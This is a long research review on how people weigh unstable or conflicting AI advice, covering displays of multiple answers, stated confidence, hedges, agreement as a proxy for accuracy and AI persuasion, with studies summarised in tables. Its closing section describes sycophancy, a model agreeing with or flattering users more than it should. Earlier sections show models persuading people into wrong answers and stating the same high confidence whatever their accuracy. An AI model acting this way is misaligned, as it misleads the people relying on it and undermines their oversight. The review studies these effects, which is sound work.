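Recent models reverse only a few percent of their verdicts when someone repeats a question, so a display of three answers to the same question would show matching answers on most files. The display might then most often make caseworkers more confident in advice they already had, including errors the model makes every time.

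### How people choose between conflicting answers

The simplest way to choose is to follow the majority. One of Lee and colleagues' participants felt confident about Germany because two of the three passages had named it. Tsuchiya and Baba distinguish informational conformity, in which people take agreement as evidence that the majority is right, from normative conformity, in which they go along with the group to fit in or avoid disapproval.

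One participant said the majority "seemed more correct" after they repeatedly saw opinions different from their own, and another said they "had to go along" with it. But participants reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In a test with another 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on reliance. People therefore probably followed the majority mostly because they took its answer as evidence of what was correct, rather than because they felt pressure to agree.

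Following the majority works if the model is usually right about that kind of question. One of Swoopes and colleagues' questions shows how it can fail. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but in a set of ten GPT-4 answers that the researchers reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira. Two of those eight then give reasoning that leads to Clarissa, without correcting the opening line.

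Anyone who counted the opening lines would have chosen the wrong answer, which led by a wide margin. Reading the reasoning would have given them a better chance of choosing correctly. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones should find the puzzle easy, but most of their answers to a harder question can still be wrong.

Other people choose the answer that reads best. One of Lee and colleagues' participants picked the passage that seemed more logical, and another picked the one that seemed more fluent. Fluency didn't indicate which passage was right in that experiment, because ChatGPT had written the right and wrong passages in the same style and structure. It probably doesn't indicate which answer is right among the contradictory legal answers in which an expert found no unsound analysis, either.

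The order of the answers can matter too. Participants did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was wrong. An office that displays several answers could randomise their order so that no answer consistently benefits from coming first.

People also fall back on their earlier judgment. One participant saw that one of two conflicting passages matched their first answer and took this as a sign that the answer could be correct. Keeping the first answer is often reasonable here, since one "approve" and one "reject" for the same file roughly cancel out.

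A caseworker who is 60% sure of "approve" should still be 60% sure after one AI agrees and another disagrees. It would be a mistake to count the matching answer as support and ignore the other. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants do not seem to have made this mistake on average. After a 3–2 split on income, their average confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. However, a minority may still have become more confident because some of the AIs agreed with them.

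### Conflicting numbers

When advice is a number, people can combine the answers instead of choosing between them. In Su and colleagues' snow experiment, when the two forecasts conflicted, participants' own estimates were only 0.27 inches from the midpoint on average, leaning slightly toward the higher forecast.

Participants also recognised that conflicting forecasts meant more uncertainty. The range of snowfall that would not have surprised them widened from 2.71 to 3.18 inches, and they became less confident in their decisions. They closed schools 63% of the time when the forecasts conflicted and 57% when they matched. Each company had issued the same numbers equally often in both conditions, so the conflict itself must have caused the difference.

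This caution made sense because the game's penalties made closing worthwhile whenever the chance of deep snow was above one in three. One forecast above six inches and one below suggest a chance of about one in three or higher.

A caseworker could use the same method to estimate living costs, though averaging would leave the model's bias in place. But "approve" and "reject" have no midpoint. The cautious choice is also less obvious, since a wrong rejection may leave someone without a home and a wrong approval may take a home from someone in greater need. Asking the applicant for more documents before deciding may be the closest equivalent to the students' caution.

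### How many answers should people see?

Conflict may make people read more carefully. Several participants in Lee and colleagues' study said that noticing a difference made them stop and think about the text. The researchers compare this to "desirable difficulties" in education, obstacles that improve learning because they demand more effort. In their statistical model, conflict raised scores on the three content questions by 0.13 of a standard deviation.

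The evidence for this benefit is weaker than it sounds. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the benefit appears only after adjusting for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when that share is a third, a half or two-thirds, so a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of conflict from that of how many passages were right. Conflict also made no difference on the question about a detail that every passage shared, although more careful reading should have helped there too.

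When the researchers analysed the groups separately, conflict improved scores for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. They then resampled their data to imitate models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. People who read two passages understood more than those who read one at every level of accuracy, while people who read three understood less. The researchers suggest that people with three passages tended to skim and follow the majority. They advise showing one answer if a model is right more than 90% of the time, and two if it is less accurate. The 90% threshold is a rough suggestion at best, because the resampling reuses answers to a single question about Nobel prizes.

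People in Tsuchiya and Baba's study did best with three AIs. When predicting income, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. The corresponding medians for dating were 68% and 64%. For reoffending, the number of AIs made no reliable difference to accuracy, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task. When five AIs split 3–2, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

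The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Lee and colleagues tested comprehension of passages of up to 180 words, while Tsuchiya and Baba tested predictions with shorter explanations. The decision trees also differed from one another, so a panel of three could correct some of one another's errors. Three answers sampled from one language model would probably correct fewer errors.

To keep the reading short, Lee and colleagues propose that software generate many answers, group those that agree and display one passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the percentage of all answers in that group. A caseworker could then see that a model had answered "approve" nine times out of ten and also read the best case for "reject". But the caseworker might mistake "90%" for the probability that "approve" is right, when it only measures how often the model gave that answer.

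## Does the confidence an AI expresses help people judge unstable advice?

A chatbot normally shows one answer, so the caseworker can't see whether it would answer differently if asked again. They do see its expressed confidence, which is the certainty stated in the answer or implied by its tone. Suppose the housing office's model, asked ten times about one file, answers "approve" six times and "reject" four times, and adds "95% confident" every time. At most six of those answers are right, so the stated confidence on this file is at least 35 percentage points too high. A caseworker who asks once sees "95%" whichever answer comes up. If the model would also answer "approve" 60% of the time in the long run, two caseworkers who each ask once will get opposite answers 48% of the time, with no sign of the disagreement in either answer.

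Believing an AI's stated confidence can mislead people. Suppose a caseworker is 60% sure of "reject" and the AI answers "approve, 95% confident". If the caseworker takes that figure at face value, by Bayes' rule they should end up 93% sure of "approve". If only 60% confidence in the AI's answer was justified, they should end up at 50% and look for more evidence.

A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its advice is right, without showing which advice is unstable. For example, a model might state 95% confidence on each of 100 files. On 90 of them, every draw is right. On the other ten, the draws split 6–4, and the majority answer is right on five. A single draw per file would then be right on 90 + 3 + 2 = 95 files on average, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it is right only half the time on the ten unstable files. Its stated confidence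 can warn the caseworker only if it is lower on those ten files than on the rest.

### Do people believe a confident adviser?

Psychologists have two rival hypotheses about expressed confidence. According to the confidence heuristic, people believe a confident adviser more because they assume the adviser is more accurate and knowledgeable. According to the calibration hypothesis, confidence makes an adviser more credible only when it is warranted, and an adviser who was confident and wrong loses more credibility than one who was hesitant and wrong.

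Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the effects of an adviser's confidence and accuracy by having people guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants spread their probability over 14 ten-pound bands, read which band an adviser chose and how confident the adviser was, and could then revise their estimates. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Whether confident or hesitant, the adviser was either right on five photographs in a row or wrong on all five by two to four bands.

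In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those photographs. Their ratings of the adviser fit the calibration hypothesis. Confident advisers got higher credibility ratings than hesitant ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale) and lower ratings when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). How much people used the advice depended mainly on the adviser's accuracy. They gave advice from accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and advice from inaccurate ones 0.54, and the adviser's confidence made no detectable difference.

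The second study, with 377 people, varied access to feedback. Some participants got it free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets on each photograph. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Feedback | Hesitant adviser | Confident adviser | Inaccurate adviser | Accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
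| None | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| For sale | 0.54 | 0.77 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

With free feedback, the difference between hesitant and confident advisers could be due to chance. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers almost completely, whether the advice was right or wrong. Hesitation therefore reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad.

Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. When people could buy feedback, 53% of those with a hesitant adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers about twice as much weight as hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while confidence had no effect on the weight that buyers gave. Because people chose whether to buy feedback, the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

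Participants had good reason to listen, because the researchers had told them, truthfully or not, that the adviser had seen a full-length photograph. That probably explains why they relied on even the hesitant advisers more than people usually rely on human advisers. Following confident advice is also sensible when confidence is related to accuracy, as it often is to some degree. Sah and colleagues deliberately removed that relationship, and it is also missing when a model states 95% confidence for stable and unstable answers alike. The row without feedback is closest to caseworkers' situation, because they rarely learn the right answer soon after deciding.

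People interpret high confidence differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, sorted people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers saw high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert, except when near-certainty was plausible. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sports results.

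Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. A caseworker could use that cue over many files, and would be right to suspect a model that always states 95%. But the cue is easy to fake, because a model whose confidence varied at random would seem just as expert as one whose confidence fell on the difficult files.

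### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

A language model's internal probabilities often indicate uncertainty that its written answer doesn't express. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this uncertainty people pick up in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for short answers, the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. Participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

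The researchers scored both by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones scores 1.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the two models answered only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so someone used to more accurate answers would guess too high. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, the typical gap between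 confidence and accuracy was about 29 percentage points for both groups.

In a further experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The models opened their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and wrote at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest versions gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The AUROC for spotting errors was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the barest. A caseworker who gets three paragraphs of reasons for "approve" may feel surer than one who gets a single line, but be no better able to judge the advice.

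Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of overconfident explanations. Training on human preferences may favour long, assured answers because people like them. Or a model may produce an answer first and then write whatever text best fits it. They tested neither idea, but if the second is right, the model would write a confident case for whichever answer it happened to produce, and the six approvals and four rejections would all read equally well.

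Readers were least confident after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Because the researchers assigned these phrases without regard to accuracy, expressions of doubt lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike. To simulate a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, they then kept only the responses in which the two happened to agree. In that subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

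However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help people who have no better one. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

These models are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. The finding about length concerns readers more than models, and there is no obvious reason it would no longer hold.

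### Hedging in words

If an AI's expressed doubt mainly helps people who can check other sources, it should help more when they have a search engine. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers based on Microsoft Copilot's responses from July 2023, and half of these answers were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

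People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it never hedged, 77.6% with general hedges and 74.8% with first-person hedges. Only the drop with first-person hedges was statistically significant. First-person hedges also raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The group without AI was the most accurate, at 74.2%, because the AI was often wrong.

An exploratory analysis separated right advice from wrong advice within the two groups that saw hedges:

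| Hedge | Right advice followed, unhedged / hedged | Wrong advice followed, unhedged / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% / 89.2% | 56.4% / 48.0% |
| General | 94.8% / 83.1% | 67.2% / 52.0% |

First-person hedges mostly reduced reliance on wrong advice. General hedges reduced reliance on everything, and on wrong advice only slightly more.

Randomly placed hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check the AI's answers. With a first-person hedge, the share of people who said they had based their answer on the AI fell from 73% to 57%, and the share who had searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a similar effect in a pilot with only six people, where "I'm not sure" raised the rate of checking sources from 30% to 70%.

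Hedges placed at random would make people less accurate if the AI were right more often. At the rates in the table, this happens once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time for first-person hedges, and about 57% for general hedges. To help people judge an AI that is usually right, hedges have to appear mainly on the answers that are likely to be wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

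How often people rely on an answer also depends on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the rate of reliance for several dozen phrases. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although few writers would treat these as different claims. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller gaps mean little.

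That range is far wider than the few points by which hedges changed agreement in the medical study. Steyvers and colleagues note that the phrases came from a simulated trivia task, not real model output. People who have little other information will naturally rely on the phrase. A caseworker reading a full recommendation also has the reasons and the case file, so a hedge in the first line will probably have a smaller effect.

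### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

A chatbot's designers can also show its confidence outside the text of the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one exchange about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water daily and keep the plant in direct sun. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label or a figure of 85% or 30%.

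High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of the answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. People rated correct answers higher than wrong ones by almost exactly the same amount, 3.77 versus 3.62. The confidence indicator had the same effect on right and wrong answers, so a low rating made people doubt both a little. Participants were judging a stranger's conversation and did not have to act on the answer, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

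The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues see a parallel with algorithm aversion and argue that people judge a confident error harshly, which would also fit the calibration hypothesis. But high confidence had already inflated trust, so some of the larger fall may just be the loss of that initial gain. Whether the answer was right mattered much more, with trust rising by 0.45 when it was right and falling by 1.42 when it was wrong.

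Interviews with eight other users show why a percentage may not help much. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings within one interview. Assuming that the AI has already checked is dangerous for an overseer, whose job is to do the checking.

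Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured what people decided. They gave 192 graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants also had links and a search box. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, the third a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth the answer with doubtful words highlighted in red.

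| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82% | 47% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 56% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 51% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 88% | 58% |

None of the displays reduced reliance on wrong advice. The only clear difference in agreement came from highlighting, which raised it overall, for both right and wrong answers. The single score may have made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though that could be chance. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group.

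The single score didn't help people, while "I'm not sure, but" did, although both studies let people search. The newer study, which tested the score, had groups about half as large, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also used the model's own scores, which Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left unadjusted, even when the model gave wrong answers high confidence. A plain sentence of doubt may also be harder to ignore than a bar.

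Highlighting marks words where the model gave alternatives a good chance, but the alternatives may be equally correct, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City" for Feynman's birthplace. A decisive error that the model makes every time would stay unmarked, and a reader who sees only a few red words could easily conclude that the rest of the text is safe.

### Does the AI's doubt spread to the user?

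An AI's expressed uncertainty can also make people less sure of their own answers. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their final answers averaged 4.25 out of 5 with no uncertainty shown, 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with a score for each step. Their confidence in the AI's answers did not change detectably. Kim and colleagues found much the same for individual questions, with people's confidence in their own answer at 4.26 instead of 4.42 after a first-person hedge.

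The single score lowered people's confidence by about 0.2 points whether the AI was right or wrong. Lower confidence would be useful if it were concentrated on the answers people got wrong, but this drop was general, like a drop in reliance on all of the AI's advice.

Feeling less sure did not always make people check the answer. Those who saw a score for each step lost the most confidence, yet they ran a web search on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and they clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer from the screen. If so, they were relying on the model's assessment of its own argument, and an overseer who does the same is using the source of the advice to settle doubts about it.

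### Confidence computed from repeated draws

Every confidence score in these experiments described a single answer. Villavicencio and colleagues sort the methods for producing such scores into three groups: asking the model how sure it is, using the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, and measuring how closely several answers to the same question agree, which is the only method that involves asking more than once.

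In the housing example, the model's stated confidence is 95%, but only six of the ten draws (60%) are "approve". The 60% figure is rough, since a 6–4 split is compatible with a long-run "approve" rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and it doesn't settle which answer the model gives more often. But the split is enough to discredit the 95% as a measure of stability. If the model really gave the same answer 95% of the time, a split as even as 6–4 would occur in about one in a thousand sets of ten draws.

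Word probabilities could in principle reveal the instability from one draw. If the model's first word is its verdict, the probabilities at that point should be near 60% and 40%. But if the model writes out its reasons first, those reasons may all support one verdict. The verdict in each draw can then have a probability near 100%, even though the draws disagree.

Agreement among a model's answers does not reveal errors that the model repeats, so Ding concludes that agreement should not serve as a confidence score by itself. Disagreement is good evidence that a caseworker should look further, but its absence is only weak evidence that they need not.

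Software is usually used to measure whether free-text answers agree, and its similarity ratings may not match a reader's. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) collected human ratings as a standard for comparison: 2,976 people made 14,880 judgements of how similar pairs of answers were, using ten answers to each of 100 prompts. It did not test whether people would rely on the resulting consistency scores.

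*RELIC* (2023) describes a system that shows users how well a model's answers agree with each other. It generates several answers to a prompt and breaks the main one into single claims, such as a footballer's nationality. A small bar above each keyword shows how many of the other answers support the claim, contradict it or leave it out. Clicking on the bar brings up the alternatives and the sentences they come from. The designers chose claims because people in their preliminary study found the probabilities of individual words hard to interpret. Some generated more answers to look for evidence even when those probabilities were high.

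One participant asked about Don Featherstone, the designer of the plastic pink flamingo. The main answer gave his birth year as 1936, but other answers gave years between 1920 and 1933. The participant settled on 1936 "since over half of the samples support this number." That was correct, and the display had shown which detail needed attention. But the participant resolved the doubt by going with the majority, which can be wrong.

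Ten people tried *RELIC*, mainly to assess whether it was usable and useful. That is too few to show whether such bars make people drop wrong claims more often than right ones. A larger test could give overseers identical recommendations and vary only what accompanies them: the model's stated confidence of 95%, the count "six of ten answers said approve", or nothing. The test would need to include errors the model repeats consistently as well as errors that appear in only some of its answers, because showing agreement could help people catch the inconsistent errors but make them trust the consistent ones more.

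The wording of the display would need testing too. A count of answers may be harder to misread than a bare "60%", because readers can see what is being counted. An office worried about false reassurance could show the count only when the answers differ. Caseworkers would soon learn that no warning means agreement, but they would not see "ten out of ten" on most files.

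## What happens when the AI disagrees with the person it advises?

A caseworker who leans towards approving a case and then sees the AI recommend rejecting it knows that one of the two answers is wrong, but may not learn which for months, if ever. The caseworker can see on every file whether the AI agreed with them, though, and many people use that to judge how good an adviser is.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

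Judging an adviser by agreement can work. Suppose the caseworker is right with probability p, the model is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q

If the caseworker does better than chance, a more accurate model will agree with them more often. A caseworker who is right on 70% of files will agree 54% of the time with a model that is right on 60% of them, and 66% of the time with one that is right on 90%. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, make the same argument and add that it depends on the two judgements being independent.

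Even then, agreement is a weak signal of the AI's accuracy. A 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 12-point difference in agreement, and over 50 files the agreement rate typically varies by about 7 points through chance alone. If the caseworker is guessing, agreement is no guide to the AI's accuracy.

When a caseworker and a model tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose 20% of files contain a letter that leads both to the wrong answer, and on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each is then right on 70% of all files. They agree on 82.5% of files, and when they agree they are right 74% of the time. If they were equally accurate but all their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58% of files but be right on 84% of those.

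An agreement rate of 82.5% should worry the caseworker, who is right on only 70% of files. Even a perfect model would agree with them only on those files, so a rate this high can't come from an independent adviser. But a caseworker who believes they are right on 90% of files won't find it suspicious.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) studied how agreement affects trust in experiments where people judged which of two boxes held more dots. According to Jaquiery and Yeung, people came to put more trust in the advisers who agreed with them more often, and were more influenced by what those advisers said. The effect was strongest when people never learned the right answer, but it persisted when they did.

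Jaquiery and Yeung then asked which advisers people would choose. In nine experiments with 360 people, participants worked with two computer-generated advisers in turn and then picked one to consult on each new question. Some judged dots, while others decided whether historical events happened before or after a given date. Without feedback, people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also favored advisers who agreed with them, which is close to answer shopping. When one adviser was accurate and the other usually agreed with them, people who got feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while preferences varied widely among those who got none.

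Jones and colleagues cite Lu and Yin (2021), along with older work, for the finding that people rely more on an AI system described as more accurate. A housing office could measure its model's accuracy on old files and tell caseworkers the result, so that they would depend less on their own agreement with the model to judge its accuracy.

### How far the advice is from the first estimate

When advice is a number, it can differ from a person's own estimate by a little or a lot. Yaniv (2004) sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, and found that people gave it less weight the further it was from their own estimate. Schultze and colleagues used finer steps, which let them detect a dip in the weight people gave to very close advice.

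In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. A computer generated advice by shifting each student's own estimate up or down by 5% to 75%, but students believed the advice came from a person who had ranked seventh out of 100 on the task. When the advice was closest to their estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. On the researchers' fitted curve, the weight of advice is about 0.14 for advice 5% away and 0.3 for advice 20% away. It peaks at roughly 0.35 at about 50%, then slowly declines.

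Suppose a caseworker estimates an applicant's living costs at £200 a week and reacts to advice like the average student in the experiment. If the model's estimate is £210, the caseworker raises theirs by about £1 and becomes more confident. If it is £300, the caseworker raises theirs by about £35 but becomes no more confident, because the increase in confidence disappeared in the experiment once advice was more than 35% to 40% away from the student's own estimate. Two caseworkers who consulted the same noisy model could therefore end up with different estimates, and the one who happened to get an answer near their own guess would be more certain.

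### Advisers that are always right, always wrong or right half the time

A yes-or-no recommendation can't differ only slightly from the caseworker's answer, so the caseworker's initial confidence matters more than the size of the disagreement. The four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an adviser argued for assigned answers, varied both participants' initial confidence and the adviser's record. In the last of five conversations, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four conversations.

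| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Participant's first answer | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | Sure, and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | Sure, and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | Sure | 90% | 55% | – |
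| 4 | Another participant | Yes | Sure | 51% | 45% | – |

Every switch in experiment 3 was a mistake, because participants started the last conversation with the right answer, held with 95% confidence on average, and the model argued for the wrong one. The switch rates of 67% and 21% are therefore rates of over-reliance, which was roughly three times as common when the model had a good record. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the model that had always been wrong.

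In experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant had felt least sure about, and half of the participants had first answered it wrong. Their average confidence was just over 20%, where 0% meant entirely unsure. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance, so the 61% switching rate for the always-wrong model is only about 21 percentage points above chance.

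In experiment 1, people learned the right answer after every conversation. When the always-wrong model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the half-right model, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. In experiment 2, which had no feedback, the rates did not change systematically.

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, they switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet resisting a wrong argument did not make them warier of the same model later. In experiment 2, they judged that the always-right model had made fewer incorrect statements than the others, but followed all three models about equally often.

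Even with feedback, people sometimes followed a model they had rated as unreliable. Participants in experiment 1 gave the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still switched to its answer.

The design may have made it unusually hard to judge a model without feedback. Participants had been right on exactly two of the first four questions, so the always-right and always-wrong models each agreed with them twice, and agreement gave them no clue about accuracy. For a caseworker who is right more often than not, agreement would be at least weak evidence that a model is accurate, as long as the model's errors were independent of their own.

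On a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right to anyone who knows the adviser's record, because they can do the opposite. The model that was right half the time was no more useful than a coin flip, and it is the closest of the three models to an inconsistent adviser. Even with feedback, 80% of unsure participants and 55% of confident ones switched to its answer.

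But the half-right model still gave only one answer per question, and it was much less accurate than a model an office would want to use. A model that is right on nine files in ten has a 66% chance of being right on four in a row, so most caseworkers would have seen a perfect record after four files.

Confident people were less likely to switch answers, especially when their first answer was right. From the pooled data on language models, the researchers estimate that people who began with a right answer would switch 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. For people who began with a wrong answer, the rates were 83% and 77%. The greater resistance among people who were right is useful, but participants were often overconfident. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

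People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the adviser, but people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

In experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line message stating the model's answer. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% after a conversation. The model's arguments therefore seem to have mattered more than its answer. The comparison is imperfect, because the instructions attributed the one-line message to "an experimental AI assistant" and called the conversation partner "an advisor".

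The AI's track record still affected whether people switched to its answer when it gave only one line and no arguments. Among people who got feedback on the AI's earlier answers, 25% switched if those answers had all been right, and 6% switched if they had all been wrong.

In experiment 4, people ended up agreeing with language models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures count all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.

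The human advisers were other participants, who often had to defend an answer they did not believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. In the last conversation, they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, and the difference between its two rates could be due to chance. The experiment shows that GPT-5 was more persuasive than an untrained stranger, but not whether people would follow an AI over an expert colleague.

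### When do people resist, and when do they give in?

These switch rates look incompatible with egocentric discounting, in which people typically move only 20% to 30% of the way to an adviser's estimate. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a caseworker is 55% sure of "approve", the model is 90% sure of "reject", and the caseworker gives the model's probability a weight of only 0.25. The caseworker's probability for "reject" becomes

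0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.56

so the decision flips. A caseworker who started 80% sure of "approve" and gave the model the same weight would end up at 0.375 for "reject" and keep the first answer. The same degree of discounting can look like capitulation in one case and stubbornness in the other.

The situations also differ. In the older experiments, people usually saw a bare number from a stranger, which is more like the one-line message than a conversation with GPT-4.5. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues had answered only about half of the initial questions correctly in the first two experiments, so deferring to a language model was often reasonable. They also had no financial reason to get the answers right, and people whose decisions have consequences may resist more.

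People can give in to an AI that disagrees with them even when nobody could prove them wrong. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, read aloud a counterargument GPT-4o had written to their answer, and then judged again.

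| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance, although older adults' ratings shifted significantly more in the switch dilemma. Older adults who reversed in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not. Age was also confounded with experience, since 84% of the younger group and only 12% of the older group had used a language model before.

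People were more likely to reverse a judgment if they had found it difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in it. Neither trust in AI nor previous use of language models made a detectable difference. A housing office therefore could not use caseworkers' trust in AI to identify those most likely to give in.

Tamura and colleagues compare their reversal rates of roughly a third with the 20% to 30% weight that people usually give advice, but that weight measures how far people move toward the advice, not how many people reverse. The study also had no group that judged twice without a counterargument, and none that read the same text from a human, so some people might have reversed anyway. Because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, a reversal can't count as over-reliance. The study does show that one model can produce an argument against whichever answer a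 person gives, and that many people then change sides.

### AI that agrees too readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate their views more than it should. A sycophantic model may give way when a user pushes back, or take the user's side from the start.

Sycophancy makes a model's agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model that would be right on 90% of files instead repeats the caseworker's view on a random half of them. If the caseworker is right 70% of the time, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, while its agreement rate rises from 66% to 83%. A caseworker who judged the model by agreement would think it had improved. When the two agree, their shared answer is right 80% of the time, down from 95%. When they disagree, the model is still right 79% of the time, because it is giving its own answer. The caseworker should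 therefore give this model's agreement less weight but take its disagreement as seriously as before.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agreement affects people's certainty in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a personal conflict where most outsiders had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving chatbot.

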